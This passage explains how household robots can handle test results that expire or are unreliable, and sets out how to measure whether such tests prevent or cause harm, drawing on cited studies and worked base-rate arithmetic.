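Planning is harder when test results can expire. Bonet and Geffner's proof that their robot would eventually reach its goal assumed that once the robot learned a fact, it would stay known. If a robot checks a dozen cups before throwing any away, the first results may expire before it finishes, and it could keep checking forever. It should instead check each cup just before throwing it away.

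A second check can be wrong too, especially when it fails to find something. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could confirm that a target was in a picture. The model found the target in only 42 of the 63 pictures where a person could see it, but raised no false alarms in the other 193. At these rates, if a target is as likely to be in view as not, there is still a 25 percent chance that it is in view when the model fails to find it. A robot that looks once for a hot pan on the worktop and doesn't find it therefore has only weak evidence that someone has taken it away.

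The robot also needs a way to record an unclear result. In *SCOPER* (2026), a robot controlled by an AI agent doesn't store the outcome of an ambiguous check as a fact. If further checks don't help, the robot may continue on a temporary assumption, which later evidence can overturn. A designer could allow such assumptions when the robot is looking for a spoon but forbid them before an irreversible action.

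### Measuring whether tests make a robot safer

An evaluator can find out how much testing helps by running the same robot on the same tasks with and without its tests. Wu and colleagues did something similar for object search, changing only how existing navigation systems decided whether they had found their target. Stopping ended the attempt, so the robot couldn't correct a wrong stop.

With one of these systems, the share of attempts that ended in a wrong stop fell from 19.4 to 6.4 percent, and failures from rejecting or abandoning a real target fell from 13.8 to 9.3 percent. But overall success rose only from 63.6 to 66.1 percent, because other failures increased from 3.2 to 18.2 percent. Some robots avoided stopping at the wrong object but later ran out of time or had a collision. Counting only successes or only wrong stops would miss much of this change.

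For a household robot, an evaluator could set up pairs of scenes that look alike from the robot's starting position but differ in the hidden fact, such as full and empty cups. The evaluator would run each scene several times and count:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harms prevented | Harms that happen without tests but not with them |
| Harms caused by testing | Breakages, spills or contamination that result from a test |
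| Missed hazards | Cases where the robot skips a necessary test or gets a wrong result, then takes the harmful action |
| Needless tests | Tests after which the robot would have done the same thing whatever the result |
| Time lost | Extra time on tasks completed both ways, plus tasks left unfinished because of testing |

A test can be needed even if it finds nothing wrong. To identify needless tests, the evaluator could replay a simulated run with a different test result and see whether the robot's next action changes. A third version of the robot could carry out every test but ignore the results. Comparing it with the version that doesn't test would show how much harm the tests cause.

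The scenes should include conditions that are likely to make the robot's tests fail. An experimenter could add glare that affects several pictures, block the camera's view of what the robot needs to check, place a fragile glass where the robot might push it, or refill a cup after the robot has checked it. The evaluator should report each condition separately, so that good results with sturdy mugs don't obscure how often wine glasses break.

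The evaluator must also account for how common each hazard is in real homes. Suppose a robot without tests throws away every cup, full or empty. A test stops it from throwing away 90 percent of full cups but breaks one cup in 100, whatever is inside. If half the cups in the experiment are full, the test prevents 45 mistakes for each cup it breaks. In a home where only 2 percent of the cups are full, it prevents 1.8. If breaking a cup is more than 1.8 times as bad as throwing away a full one, the test does more harm than good in that home.

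Serious harms may be so rare that an experiment misses them. If a robot causes none in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a robot that takes 20 irreversible actions a day would make a serious mistake every five days on average.
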